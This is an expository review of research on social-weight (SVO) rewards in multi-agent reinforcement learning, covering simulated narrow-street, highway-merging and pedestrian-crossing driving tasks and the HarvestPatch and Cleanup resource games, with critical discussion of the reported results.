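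A car's reward also leaves out the other car's loss in a collision. If a car at 8 metres per second hits one that is standing still, the first loses 8 and the second loses 3. In this experiment, a high c therefore makes a car take the other's speed into account, but not its safety. Killing told Tech Briefs that crashing at speed was meant to be worse than running out of time. But a collision at low speed carries the same penalty as a timeout, so a stuck car has little incentive to avoid a slow collision.

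### Learning to face a car with an unknown weight

Killing and colleagues trained their conditioned policy in self-play with a new algorithm, Discrete Asymmetric Soft Actor-Critic (DASAC). Each car's randomly drawn value of c stayed fixed for the whole meeting, and the other car could not observe it.

DASAC trains two networks. The policy drives the car, and a critic estimates how much future reward each of the three decisions will bring. The car needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use the other car's value of c, steering angle and acceleration, which a real car would not have. This makes training more stable. A decision that worked well earlier may fail later because the other car has also been learning or now has a different c, and the critic can account for some of these differences.

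The critic's estimates give a target probability for each decision:

probability ∝ exp(estimated value / α)

The constant α, called the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Some randomness helps the cars explore and keeps more than one solution available. It could also make behaviour change gradually with c, even where game theory predicts a sudden change at a threshold. Suppose a car chooses only between going and waiting, the difference in reward lasts for five steps, nothing else matters and α is 1. At c = 0, going is worth 4 more than waiting, so the car would go 98 per cent of the time. At c = 0.3, going is worth 1.6 more, and the car would go 83 per cent of the time. At c = 0.5, the two are worth the same, and it would go 50 per cent of the time.

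Training brings the policy as close to the target probabilities as it can get without the critic's extra information. With the measure of closeness that Killing and colleagues used, the best match comes from averaging the critic's values over all the situations that fit what the car observes. While the oncoming car is far away, it could have almost any c, so the policy averages over many kinds of driver. Once that car slows down or enters the narrow part, fewer kinds fit the observations. Killing described the learned response as doing the opposite of the other car, going if it slows down and slowing down if it goes.

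Killing and colleagues also used a curriculum, a sequence of training stages of different difficulty. More parked cars leave fewer gaps, so the drivers have to plan further ahead.

| Stage | 6 parked cars per side | 7 per side | 8 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The cars learned basic driving in stage A and then alternated between stages B and C. If training had instead become harder over time, the network might have learned to associate a crowded street with how the other car drove at that point.

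### Success rates and crossing times

For the main test, Killing and colleagues gave each car one of six values of c, from 0 to 0.5, and simulated each of the 36 pairings from 1,000 starting positions. At c = 0.3, the best DASAC policy got through 99.5 per cent of the time, whatever the other car's value, which is about five failures in 1,000 meetings. Chance alone could easily have made that three or eight, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

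Killing and colleagues also tested policies from three training runs per algorithm, taking one every 100 epochs between epochs 1,500 and 2,500, and averaged the results. They compared DASAC with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and soft Q-learning (SQL), a version that keeps its choices partly random. Neither of these methods trains with a critic that has the extra information.

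They also wrote two rule-based drivers. One pulls into the next free gap once the other car is closer than 90 metres. The other predicts where the two cars could collide and heads for the farthest gap it can reach in time.

| Driver | Success (%) | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | 89.10 | – |
| Prediction rule | 96.40 | – |
| DQN | 97.30 | 6.31 |
| SQL | 97.11 | 5.74 |
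| DASAC without the curriculum | 98.36 | 6.45 |
| DASAC | 99.09 | 5.53 |
| DASAC against policies from other training runs | 99.05 | 3.06 |

In their conference talk, which Tech Briefs published with its interview, Killing and colleagues defined the learned drivers' success rate as the rate at the value of c that works best for the first car, not as an average over all 36 pairings. The result of "over 99%" therefore applies to a car with a well-chosen c. The spread is how far the success rate drops from there towards less favourable pairings. If the spread extends to the worst pairing, DASAC succeeded there about 93.6 per cent of the time on average and failed about seven times as often as at the best setting.

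Compared with DQN, DASAC cut failures at the best setting from 2.7 per cent to 0.9 per cent. It did less to make the cars robust to a badly chosen c. Its spread of 5.53 points is only slightly smaller than SQL's 5.74. Killing and colleagues nevertheless called their best DASAC policy significantly more robust than the DQN one.

The two rule-based drivers failed mostly when the street looked nearly the same from both ends, so that both cars had the same options. The learned cars could usually settle who went first even when they shared the same network and the same c. Killing and colleagues thought this was because the network can respond to small details of the other car's movements. Random decision timing and randomness in the policy may also have helped break ties.

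Crossing times rose with a car's own c, as expected if more cooperative cars wait more often. Killing and colleagues plotted the times for the best DASAC policy on a scale from about 16 to 24 seconds, while the scale for DQN ran to 28. They did not report collisions and timeouts separately, so it is unclear whether a higher c made crashes rarer or the cars failed about as often but in a different way.

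### Two selfish cars and two considerate ones

The worst results came from pairings of two very uncooperative cars or two very cooperative ones. Killing and colleagues show both on their project page, *High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, where they describe two uncooperative cars as playing "a game of chicken", each trying to get through first. Killing told Tech Briefs that the policies resolve most such meetings, but that human passengers might be unhappy with some of the manoeuvres.

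Two highly cooperative cars have the opposite problem, because neither has a preference about who goes first. The project page describes their driving as "extremely cautious and indecisive" and equally inefficient. Carnegie Mellon University's account gives the extreme case of a driver who always pulls over for oncoming traffic and "may never make it down the street".

Neither car benefits from this hesitation, since at c = 0.5 each loses 0.4 per step while both stand still. The social weight removes the conflict over who goes first but does not determine which car does, as game theory predicts for players who cannot agree on turns. Unsurprisingly, then, the best policy did well at c = 0.3, where a car still has some preference for going first but gives up less by waiting than a selfish car does.

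*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) gives a driving agent at an intersection instructions that address the same two failures. In these instructions, each driver's style is an SVO angle, from aggressive near 0° to accommodating near 90°, and the two angles should add up to about 90°. If the sum approaches 180° early or midway through the encounter, both drivers are too accommodating, and the agent should accelerate. If the sum approaches 0° midway through or later, the agent should slow down to avoid a collision.

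This advice would not work as a rule for choosing reward weights. Two angles that add up to 90° correspond to values of c that add up to 1. Within Killing and colleagues' range, only two cars with c = 0.5 meet that condition, and that pairing hesitates. The advice makes more sense if the angles describe how each driver is currently behaving. An agent that follows it changes its style during a meeting, whereas a car in the narrow-street experiment keeps the same c throughout and can respond only through its learned policy.

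### Unfamiliar partners

Killing and colleagues paired policies from different training runs to check whether the cars could deal only with copies of themselves. The success rate hardly changed, at 99.05 per cent, and the spread fell from 5.53 to 3.06 points. They suggested that two copies of a policy share the same weaknesses, while a different policy can often compensate for a mistake.

The result shows that the cars did not depend on meeting exact copies of themselves, but their partners were still very similar. They had learned with the same algorithm and reward, chose from the same three decisions and had values of c from the same range. A human driver could differ in all these ways.

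Driving policies trained in self-play may do worse with partners unlike themselves. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), such policies almost never caused collisions with traffic that used the same kind of policy. They did worse in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following the car ahead, and training for 100 billion steps did not close the gap.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe a failure that closely resembles the one on the narrow street. They tested their cars in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies its own traffic. When one of their cars tried to pass a vehicle in front of it and met an oncoming car, the two sometimes braked in time to avoid a collision and then stayed where they were. Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies relied too heavily on the cooperation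 of other vehicles. They had not trained their cars with a social weight, so the failure is not evidence against c itself. It shows that a car can learn to resolve a stand-off with cars like itself and still get stuck with a driver that does not react as expected.

### How far the change is interpretable

Interpretable behaviour should let an observer describe how a car's actions change with c and predict what the car will do at a new setting. Killing and colleagues supported their claim with example paths for four pairings of cars with c = 0.1 or 0.4, coloured to show where each car followed the lane, pulled over or braked. More cooperative cars yield early, while less cooperative ones put their own progress first. The examples on the project page use the same parking pattern and network and vary only c, so c is a plausible cause of this difference.

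The three named decisions make the paths easier to follow than raw steering commands would. But a few selected examples cannot show how often a car behaves this way. Killing and colleagues did not report how often cars pulled over at each value of c, although they could have counted this in their 36,000 simulated meetings per policy. They also did not ask anyone to predict a car's behaviour from its c, or to infer its c from its behaviour.

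The curves for success and crossing time cover many more meetings, but they show little about what the cars did. A longer crossing time could mean that a car waited in a gap to let the other pass, drove more slowly or hesitated. The success rate is also a poor guide to c, because it can fall at both ends of c's range. Even a count of decisions would be hard to interpret, since a car that brakes in the shared lane may be giving way or forcing the other car to give way.

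Sisask and colleagues used a more informative method on a different set of inputs. Their network receives the sizes of several penalties, including those for collisions and for leaving the road, each drawn from 0 to 1. They recorded events during the last tenth of training and compared their frequency with the penalty settings. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but above 0.25 the setting made no visible difference. Example paths at 0.1 and 0.4 would have shown a change, but not that the setting had almost no effect over three quarters of its range.

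Their collision data also show that the result can depend heavily on the other driver. Cars with a collision penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. If one car had a low penalty, the other car's penalty made little difference. A similar count for the narrow street could show whether who yields depends more on a car's own c or on the pairing.

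What c means in the reward also differs from how people describe it. Carnegie Mellon University's account explains cooperativeness as how likely a driver is to pull over, but in the reward, a car at c = 0.5 gains as much from the speed term whichever car goes first. Such cars still yield early, and a likely reason is the mix of partners in training. The average oncoming car had c = 0.25 and therefore more to gain from going first, so waiting was usually the safer choice.

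If this explanation is right, the same c would lead to different behaviour after training with different partners. A car at c = 0.5 that had met only more considerate cars might learn to go first. The experiment supports the claim that c changed driving in a sensible direction for these cars and partners, but it does not establish that an operator could rely on a given value of c to produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

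### Later work on narrow roads

No replication or direct follow-up of the experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. Killing told Tech Briefs that the next steps were to pair the car with a human driver, allow it to reverse, and move from simulation to a real vehicle. Other groups have since worked on some of these steps, but without a social weight.

Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested negotiation in narrow lanes both in simulation and on a real vehicle. Their learned component adjusts how far ahead the car's motion planner predicts, which changes the car's driving style in response to other road users. With c, by contrast, an operator chooses the level of consideration in advance.

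In *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024), Zhang, Guang and colleagues treated the problem largely as one of geometry. Their method assumes that each car keeps as close as possible to the kerb and the parked cars on its side, and then finds the gaps where two cars can pass. It compares these gaps using the cars' positions and speeds and plans a path into the best one, reversing in if necessary. They tested the method in simulation and in real-world scenarios. They described their narrow-road model as the first of its kind, and did not include the study by Killing and colleagues among the three earlier studies they considered most relevant.

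Both approaches address a problem that a social weight does not solve. A car that is willing to wait must still find a gap it can reach, and choose it early enough for the other driver to respond. Such a planner could be combined with a social weight, which would then affect the choice between gaps that suit one car or the other. It is also unknown how people would respond to different values of c on such a street, since Killing and colleagues tested their cars only against each other.

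## Highway merging, pedestrian crossings and traffic simulators

The two cars on the narrow street had the same task, but in other driving situations the interests differ more. A car joining a highway needs a gap, and the cars already there lose time by opening one. Several research groups have put a social weight into the reward for such tasks, mostly as an SVO angle φ. They use nearly the same formula but differ in what they count as the others' outcome, which affects what a more altruistic car learns to do.

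### Opening a gap for a merging car

In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained a group of self-driving cars on a simulated highway that a human-driven car tries to join from a ramp. Simple driver models from the traffic literature control the human-driven vehicles. The researchers assumed that all these drivers are selfish, so the self-driving cars have to make any gap for the merging car. At each step, a self-driving car can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

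A car's own outcome combines measures such as distance and speed with a penalty for unnecessary manoeuvres. The others' outcome is the sum of this quantity over every other vehicle the car observes, including the one on the ramp. Because it is a sum, the car's own share of the total weight shrinks as traffic gets denser. If a car at 45° observes ten others, all eleven vehicles count equally, and its own outcome gets 9 per cent of the weight. For its own outcome to weigh as much as the ten others combined, the angle would have to be about 6°.

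Toghi and colleagues compared selfish cars (0°) with cars at 45° in 3,000 test episodes. Among selfish cars, the merging car usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. Among cars at 45°, it usually merged and travelled about 450 metres. Fewer episodes had a collision at 45°, and the average distance travelled by all vehicles was longer.

In one example, the self-driving car that meets the merging car has other vehicles to its left, so it stays in its lane and slows down, holding back the traffic behind it. In another, the left lane is open, so the self-driving car moves over. In a third, it lets the merging car in and then changes lane again to regain speed.

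In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, the same researchers split the others' outcome into one part for self-driving cars and one for human drivers, with a second angle setting the relative weight of the two. When the cars gave weight to each other's outcomes but not to human drivers', a human-driven car failed to merge in most episodes, as it did among selfish cars. When they gave weight to both, it failed in 12.2 per cent of episodes.

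That success required several altruistic cars. In a test with four self-driving cars among 20 human-driven ones, the researchers made only the car nearest the ramp altruistic, and the merging car failed 74.4 per cent of the time. One car can slow down, but the cars ahead of it also have to speed up to make room. An operator who raised the weight in a single car might therefore see almost no benefit on this road, even though the same setting works well for a group.

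The reward also included a bonus for a successful merge, which the researchers describe as about ten times as influential as the other terms. The cars therefore learned mainly to get one particular vehicle onto the highway. This aim is narrower than increasing every vehicle's speed, which may explain why the effect is so large.

### Why the middle of the range did best

The same study looked for the best angle between 0° and 90°. The researchers trained many sets of cars at different angles, tested each set, and chose the angle with the lowest value of

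0.5 × share of episodes with a crash + 0.5 × share of episodes with a failed merge

Neither extreme did best. The researchers plot both rates against the angle but do not state the best value in the text. Nothing in the formula ensures that the result has a single lowest point as the angle changes, although the researchers call the search a convex optimisation problem. Only the weighting of the two rates is convex, in the sense that the weights add up to 1.

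The rates of failed merges and crashes also overlap, because a vehicle in this simulator cannot stop on the ramp and hits the barrier at the end if it fails to merge. With four altruistic cars, 12.2 per cent of episodes had a failed merge and 12.8 per cent had a crash. The best angle is therefore largely the one that gets the most cars off this ramp. The search gave no weight to the altruistic cars' own travel time, but in this case both they and the human-driven vehicles travelled farther than in traffic with selfish self-driving cars.

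Poots found a similar pattern in 2024 with the roles reversed. In RACE-SM, the social weight is in the merging car's reward and applies to the vehicles just ahead of and behind it in the lane it joins. The ramp leads into a 200-metre merging lane, and the car chooses its acceleration and when to change lane. Poots trained separate policies and compared three angles over 100 merges each.

| Per 100 merges | 0° | 45° | 90° |
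|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts (someone brakes hard) | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Less than 10 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Vehicle behind less than 10 seconds from hitting the car | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Far from the middle of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average speed when merging (m/s) | 21.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

(The paper's text and table disagree about whether the 3 merges at 45° concern the vehicle ahead or the one behind. The overall pattern is the same either way.)

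The design of the reward explains much of this result. Poots gave the car's own half of the reward a penalty for entering faster than the vehicle ahead, and the others' half a penalty for entering slower than the vehicle behind. The car therefore has no reason to avoid cutting in front of faster traffic at 0°, or to avoid running up on the vehicle ahead at 90°. Only an angle in between includes both penalties, so a middle setting was likely to do best regardless of whether altruism itself helps.

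The formula also explains the speeds. Each extra metre per second adds 1/13 to the car's own half of the formula. If the car is slower than the vehicle behind it, the same increase adds 8/13 to the others' half. A car with a higher social weight therefore merges faster, whereas on the narrow street a higher weight made cars take longer to get through.

The row for keeping to the middle of the gap does not fit. This term belongs to the others' half of the reward, so it should matter most at 90°, yet the car did worst on it there. More weight on a term did not reliably produce more of the behaviour it rewards. With only 100 merges at each angle, chance could also explain some of the differences, such as 2 conflicts versus 7.

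### Stopping for a pedestrian

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, a car encounters one pedestrian who wants to cross a straight road. The car controls only its acceleration. Its own part of the reward includes 40 for reaching the end of the road, a penalty of 100 for a collision and a term that encourages it to finish quickly. The pedestrian's part is the pedestrian's walking speed towards the far side. This part counts only while the pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and it shrinks towards zero when the two are close, because a car that stops very near a person can be frightening or dangerous.

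Crosato and colleagues trained separate policies at 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, and described the resulting styles as ranging from aggressive to pro-social. In their examples, the car at 0° accelerates to keep the pedestrian from crossing, while at 80° it slows down early and lets the pedestrian cross. The average minimum distance between car and pedestrian grew with the angle.

No policy had a collision in its test episodes, 1,000 with an attentive pedestrian and 1,000 with one who crossed without regard to the car. The policy at 0° stopped for the inattentive pedestrian, so it distinguished between situations where accelerating would work as a threat and those where it would cause a crash. This is the clearest case so far of a selfish car that is safe in the narrow sense of avoiding collisions but still unpleasant for pedestrians to encounter.

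The collision penalty, however, is part of the car's own half of the reward, so it falls as the car becomes more altruistic. It is 100 at 0°, about 77 at 40° and about 17 at 80°, and would be zero at 90°. The car at 80° still avoided collisions, probably because it earned most of its reward by waiting at a distance. If helping the pedestrian required driving close by, 80° could be riskier than a lower setting. Poots avoided this problem by keeping the crash penalty outside both halves.

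Crosato and colleagues also used two learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). At the same angle, cars trained with SAC tended to stop much earlier and keep a larger distance than those trained with PPO. An operator can therefore use the angle to order policies from one algorithm, but cannot tell from the angle alone what distance a car will keep. Each policy had a fixed angle, so changing the car's style meant switching to another network. The researchers planned to make the angle an input instead, as Killing and colleagues had done with c.

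### The same angle after different training

The narrow-street experiment left open whether a given weight would produce the same behaviour after training with other partners. Crosato and colleagues came across this question by accident. Their simulated pedestrian decides whether to cross by comparing the time until the car arrives with the time it needs to cross, and also responds to the car's acceleration. Its choices matched data from two experiments with people reasonably well. But the car became aggressive, even at angles close to 90°, when it was trained with this cautious pedestrian from the start. The pedestrian rarely stepped out, so the car seldom had a chance to learn that braking could earn it the pedestrian's part of the reward.

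Using a reckless pedestrian, who always crosses, for the first half of training solved the problem. The formula and the angles stayed the same, so a car with an angle near 90° could either hurry past or stop early, depending on which pedestrians it had trained with.

In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) studied how the performance of altruistic cars depends on the human drivers they train among. They trained the cars among conservative, moderate, aggressive or mixed drivers, on roads where another vehicle had to merge or exit, and then tested each group of cars in all the other conditions. Cars trained among conservative drivers did worst among aggressive ones. The researchers believed that these cars had learned to rely on the human drivers, who usually made room. Training among moderate or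 mixed drivers transferred better to the other conditions.

Valiente and colleagues measured the benefit of altruism as the difference in crashes, or in distance travelled, between altruistic and selfish self-driving cars. This benefit also grew as the simulated drivers became more aggressive, because an altruistic car can help little where drivers already make room.

The gain from altruism could come from facing selfish drivers, fast and close-following drivers, or both. Valiente and colleagues distinguish aggressiveness from selfishness and point out that a driver can be selfish and cautious, but their simulated drivers do not separate the two traits. The lane-changing model includes a politeness factor, a kind of social weight that sets how much a driver minds making others brake. They set it to 0 for aggressive drivers, 0.3 for moderate ones and 1 for conservative ones. The aggressive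 drivers also follow the vehicle ahead by only half a second, while the conservative ones leave 3 seconds.

Their cars also have a separate check that blocks any manoeuvre that would soon lead to a collision. The car then picks the best remaining manoeuvre, or the least dangerous one if all are unsafe. The social weight therefore affects the choice between acceptable actions, and avoiding a crash depends less on getting the reward exactly right.

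### An angle and a magnitude

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SocialDriveGen* that a single angle mixes up selfish and reckless drivers. A selfish driver cares only about their own safety and comfort, while a reckless driver doesn't care about anyone's. No angle describes the reckless driver, because cos φ and sin φ can't both be near zero. The linear mix has the same limit because its weights add up to 1.

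They also object to counting the other driver's whole reward. A driver can guess that others want to be safe and comfortable, but usually cannot know where they are going. Their formula therefore keeps goals separate:

reward = λ × (cos φ × own safety and comfort + sin φ × other's safety and comfort) + own goal

The angle φ sets how a driver weighs its own safety and comfort against the other driver's, and the magnitude λ sets how much safety and comfort count compared with reaching the goal. A selfish driver has λ = 1 and φ = 0°, while a reckless one has a λ close to zero.

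SocialDriveGen generates traffic scenes for testing other systems, rather than training a car to drive. It starts from recordings of real traffic. A model that processes images and text picks two vehicles and proposes a manoeuvre for each, such as a lane change. A language model turns the proposal into a goal reward. A diffusion model, which builds vehicle paths by removing noise in small steps, produces many candidates and uses the reward to choose which to keep at each step. The social weight therefore selects behaviour directly, without a period of trial and error in which the agent might fail to discover what the reward favours.

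Tian and colleagues varied one setting at a time and kept the surrounding vehicles selfish. In the table, a close encounter is one with a time to collision below 4 seconds.

| λ | φ | Weight on own safety and comfort | Weight on other's | Close encounters (%) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 67.3 | 8.11 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 63.6 | 7.97 | 0.48 |
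| 1 | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | 72.7 | 8.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 0.50 | 0 | 65.5 | 8.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 0.30 | 0 | 69.1 | 8.28 | 0.69 |

Changing the angle shifts the number of close encounters in the expected direction, but only slightly. All the percentages are multiples of 1/55, which suggests 55 scenes. If so, the selfish setting produced 37 close encounters, the prosocial one 35 and the spiteful one 40. The magnitude has a much clearer effect on the goal reward, which nearly doubles as λ falls to 0.3, as expected when everything that competes with the goal counts for less.

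The prosocial vehicles also did better on their own goals than the selfish ones. This may be partly because moving from 0° to 45° also lowers the weight on the driver's own comfort, although moving to −45° lowers it by the same amount and the goal reward fell in that case. Perhaps vehicles that leave each other room complete their manoeuvres more easily.

The two-part dial makes it possible to describe a reckless driver, but these results do not yet show that an observer could tell a reckless driver from a selfish one in the generated traffic. According to the abstract, the scenes make driving policies more robust, but the experiments measure only the scenes. To check that claim, researchers would have to train or test a driving policy on the scenes, which would be worthwhile given how much Valiente and colleagues' results depended on the drivers their cars had trained with.

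### Many weights in one network

By 2026, developers were training driving policies by self-play on a far larger scale, and some of these policies receive their reward weights as inputs. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single network over more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. The network controls every vehicle, and each vehicle draws its own random reward weights at the start of an episode, a scheme taken from an earlier system, GigaFlow.

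This is the same kind of conditioned policy as in the narrow-street experiment, but with many adjustable weights instead of one. But none of the weights that Xiong and colleagues name in their main text is social. They cover reaching the goal, collisions, comfort, lane alignment, lane centring, speed and obeying traffic rules. A vehicle with a high collision weight will be safer for others to meet, but only because a crash lowers its own reward. It gains no reward when another vehicle gets through faster. The weights in Sisask and colleagues' self-play system were likewise penalties for the car's own conduct.

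Adding a social weight looks technically simple. Each vehicle already observes the movements of those around it, so a designer could add their speed as another term in the reward and draw its weight at random like the others. The designer could then test c with a wide range of partners and see how it interacts with other weights, such as the weight on comfort.

Xiong and colleagues also moved their policy from simplified traffic data to camera images. They kept the part of the network that chooses actions, which still takes the reward weights as input, and trained new parts to give it the same kind of information from images. If one of these weights were social, it might still work with camera images, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

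### Rewarding influence itself

A social weight affects how much a car interacts with others only indirectly. A car at 45° may slow down far away and let the other pass without any back-and-forth. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, put the interaction itself into the reward:

reward = own + k × influence

The influence term measures how much the other party's past behaviour affects the agent's present action. It is a form of transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing one process's history reduces uncertainty about another's next step. Suppose a robot can move left, straight on or right, and all three seem equally likely to an observer who ignores a nearby person's moves. The observer's uncertainty is then 1.58 bits. If knowing the person's past moves makes the robot's move certain, the uncertainty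 falls to zero and the influence is 1.58 bits. The influence is zero if the robot acts the same whatever the person does.

A positive k rewards the robot for responding visibly to the other agent, and a negative k rewards it for ignoring them. The term doesn't measure whether the response helps. A robot that always steps out of a person's way can have the same influence score as one that always steps into it, in which case only the rest of the reward distinguishes them.

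Jiang and colleagues first tested this in a corridor game on a small grid, with k set to −10, 0 or 10. Two players walk towards each other, each randomly assigned the goal of meeting the other or passing, and neither knows the other's goal. When the goals matched, two ordinary agents succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for two agents with a positive k. Two agents with a negative k succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time, about the same as moving at random.

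When the goals conflicted, an agent with a positive k won only 36.6 per cent of its games against an ordinary one, because its behaviour was easy to read and this helped the opponent. The agent gained nothing from the opponent's success, so its behaviour only resembles altruism.

The effect also depended on the partner. With a rule-based partner that moved directly towards or away from the agent, ordinary agents reached shared goals 43.1 per cent of the time. Agents with a negative k now reached them 69.8 per cent of the time, close to the 73.6 per cent for agents with a positive k. One likely reason is that two people who both react to each other can keep stepping the same way, so a partner that always reacts does best with an agent that holds a steady course.

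In a virtual version with 26 people, the differences were smaller. People with the same goal as the agent succeeded more often with a positive k than with a negative one, and no other difference between the agents was statistically significant. With a physical robot, a positive k helped people when the goals matched but made them do worse when the goals conflicted.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a highway with several vehicles, where rewarding influence made the driving more assertive and penalising it made the driving more conservative. In the corridor, the same sign of k that produced assertive driving had made an agent lose more often. A designer who wants a considerate car therefore cannot use k as a substitute for a social weight. It could be useful alongside one, for a car that is willing to give way but does so in a way the other driver doesn't notice.

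### From simulated roads to real ones

In a simulator, unlike on a real street, researchers can repeat the same encounter thousands of times, change only the social weight, and count dangerous outcomes without hurting anyone. The results above are good evidence that this weight can change gaps, speeds and stopping distances among simulated road users.

The rates themselves carry over less well to real roads. Toghi and colleagues left out episodes in which merging was trivially easy or impossible, and on their ramp most failed merges ended in crashes. A crash rate of 12.8 per cent is therefore useful for comparing cars in that simulator, but it does not predict the rate on a highway. Poots found no collisions in 100 merges at 45°, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. With no collisions in 1,000 episodes, the limit is about 0.3 per cent, still far too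 high for a car on public roads. Tian and colleagues note that proving human-level safety by driving would take billions of kilometres.

More distance alone would not settle the question. Xiong and colleagues trained their network over billions of kilometres, but copies of the same network controlled the other vehicles. The merging studies simulated human drivers with formulas. Toghi and colleagues argued that models of human driving may fail once people share the road with self-driving cars, because people then drive differently. They wanted their cars to learn human behaviour from experience instead. In their simulator, however, that experience came from the same kind of formulas, which do not account for drivers changing their behaviour when they notice that the car ahead always makes room.

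The simulated cars also perceive more than real ones would, and a real car won't yield to a pedestrian it fails to detect, whatever its social weight. Toghi and colleagues' cars share their observations by radio, and Poots assumed that the merging car can detect every relevant vehicle.

Crosato and colleagues planned to bring people into their simulation through virtual reality. This would test the assumption, built into their reward, that a pedestrian who sees the car slow down will understand that it is yielding and start to cross.

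## Resource-sharing games that measure single actions

In the driving experiments, researchers mostly judged how considerate a car was from its speed, crossing time or crash rate, which depend on many things besides the social weight. Grid-world games, in which agents move between squares on a small map and collect apples or other resources, give more direct evidence. These games include at least one action that clearly helps or harms the other players, such as cleaning a river on which everyone's apples depend. Researchers can count how often an agent takes this action and compare the count with the agent's social weight.

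### The last apple and the polluted river

In 2020, McKee and colleagues used two such games, HarvestPatch and Cleanup. In both, five agents play for 1,000 steps, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Each agent sees only the 15-by-15 grid of squares around it.

In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches. They grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, but once an agent picks the last apple in a patch, nothing grows there again. Taking that last apple gives an agent an immediate reward of 1, while leaving it benefits the agent only later, and only if the others leave it too.

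In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard near a river. Pollution builds up in the river, which slows and eventually stops the apples' growth. An agent can clean the river, but it has to leave the orchard to do so, and cleaning earns no reward. Cleanup therefore measures work for the common good, unlike HarvestPatch, which measures restraint.

Agents in both games can also fire a beam, which lowers their own reward by 1 and the reward of the agent they hit by 50. They fired it often at the start of training and soon learned to stop.

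McKee and colleagues trained the agents with the target form of the reward. They set w, the strength of its penalty, to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. In a preliminary search, all-altruist populations had earned the most at these values. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations of 30 agents, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, in each of which the agents' angles varied around an average between 15° and 75°.

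### What agents did at higher settings

To study single actions, the researchers took one successful mixed population per game, with an average SVO angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. They estimated how each behaviour changed with an agent's SVO. The estimates in the table are assumed to be per degree.

| Game | Behaviour | Change per degree | Change from 60° to 90° |
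|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Sparing last apples (score from 0 to 1) | 0.0065 | 0.20 |
| HarvestPatch | Distance kept from other agents | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Cleanup | Pollution cleaned per episode | 1.68 | 50 |
| Cleanup | Apples in view when leaving to clean | 0.028 | 0.84 |

Each of these four results would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (the largest p-value was 0.016). The score for sparing last apples is 1 if an agent never takes one, and taking one early lowers the score more than taking one late. Distance between agents helps because several agents in one patch would soon take all its apples. The last row measures foresight because an agent that leaves while it can still see apples starts cleaning before the orchard is empty.

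These predictions are more specific than any the driving studies offer. For example, an agent at 90° would be expected to clean about 50 more units of pollution per episode than one at 60°. But the estimates come from a single population in each game, and nearly all the agents had angles between 60° and 90°. The estimates also describe how an agent differed from its companions, so raising the whole group's angle might not have the same effect.

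Agents with higher targets also observed higher angles, meaning that more of the reward went to others. The observed angle rose by 1.51° per degree of SVO in HarvestPatch and by 2.08° in Cleanup. It generally stayed below the target, however, so McKee and colleagues concluded that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their SVO would suggest. Part of this shortfall is mathematically unavoidable, because an agent observes more than 45° only if it earns less than the average of the others. The five agents in a group cannot all do that, so at least one must fall short if they all aim for about 75°.

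### Altruists who divided into takers and servers

In the table, equality ranges from 0, if one agent earns everything, to 1, if every agent earns the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
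| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists earned more than two and a half times as many apples as selfish agents in HarvestPatch, but the apples were divided very unequally among them. The totals seem to cover all 30 agents, which would make the average about 52 apples per altruist and 20 per selfish agent. The altruists' equality score of 0.29 is roughly what 30 agents would get if nine split all the apples equally and the other 21 got none.

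McKee and colleagues explain this as a way of resolving a conflict between identical preferences. Every agent at 90° prefers that the others get the reward, but some agent has to take it. Most of the agents support the group and leave the apples to others, as they prefer, while a few specialise in taking the reward despite their preference.

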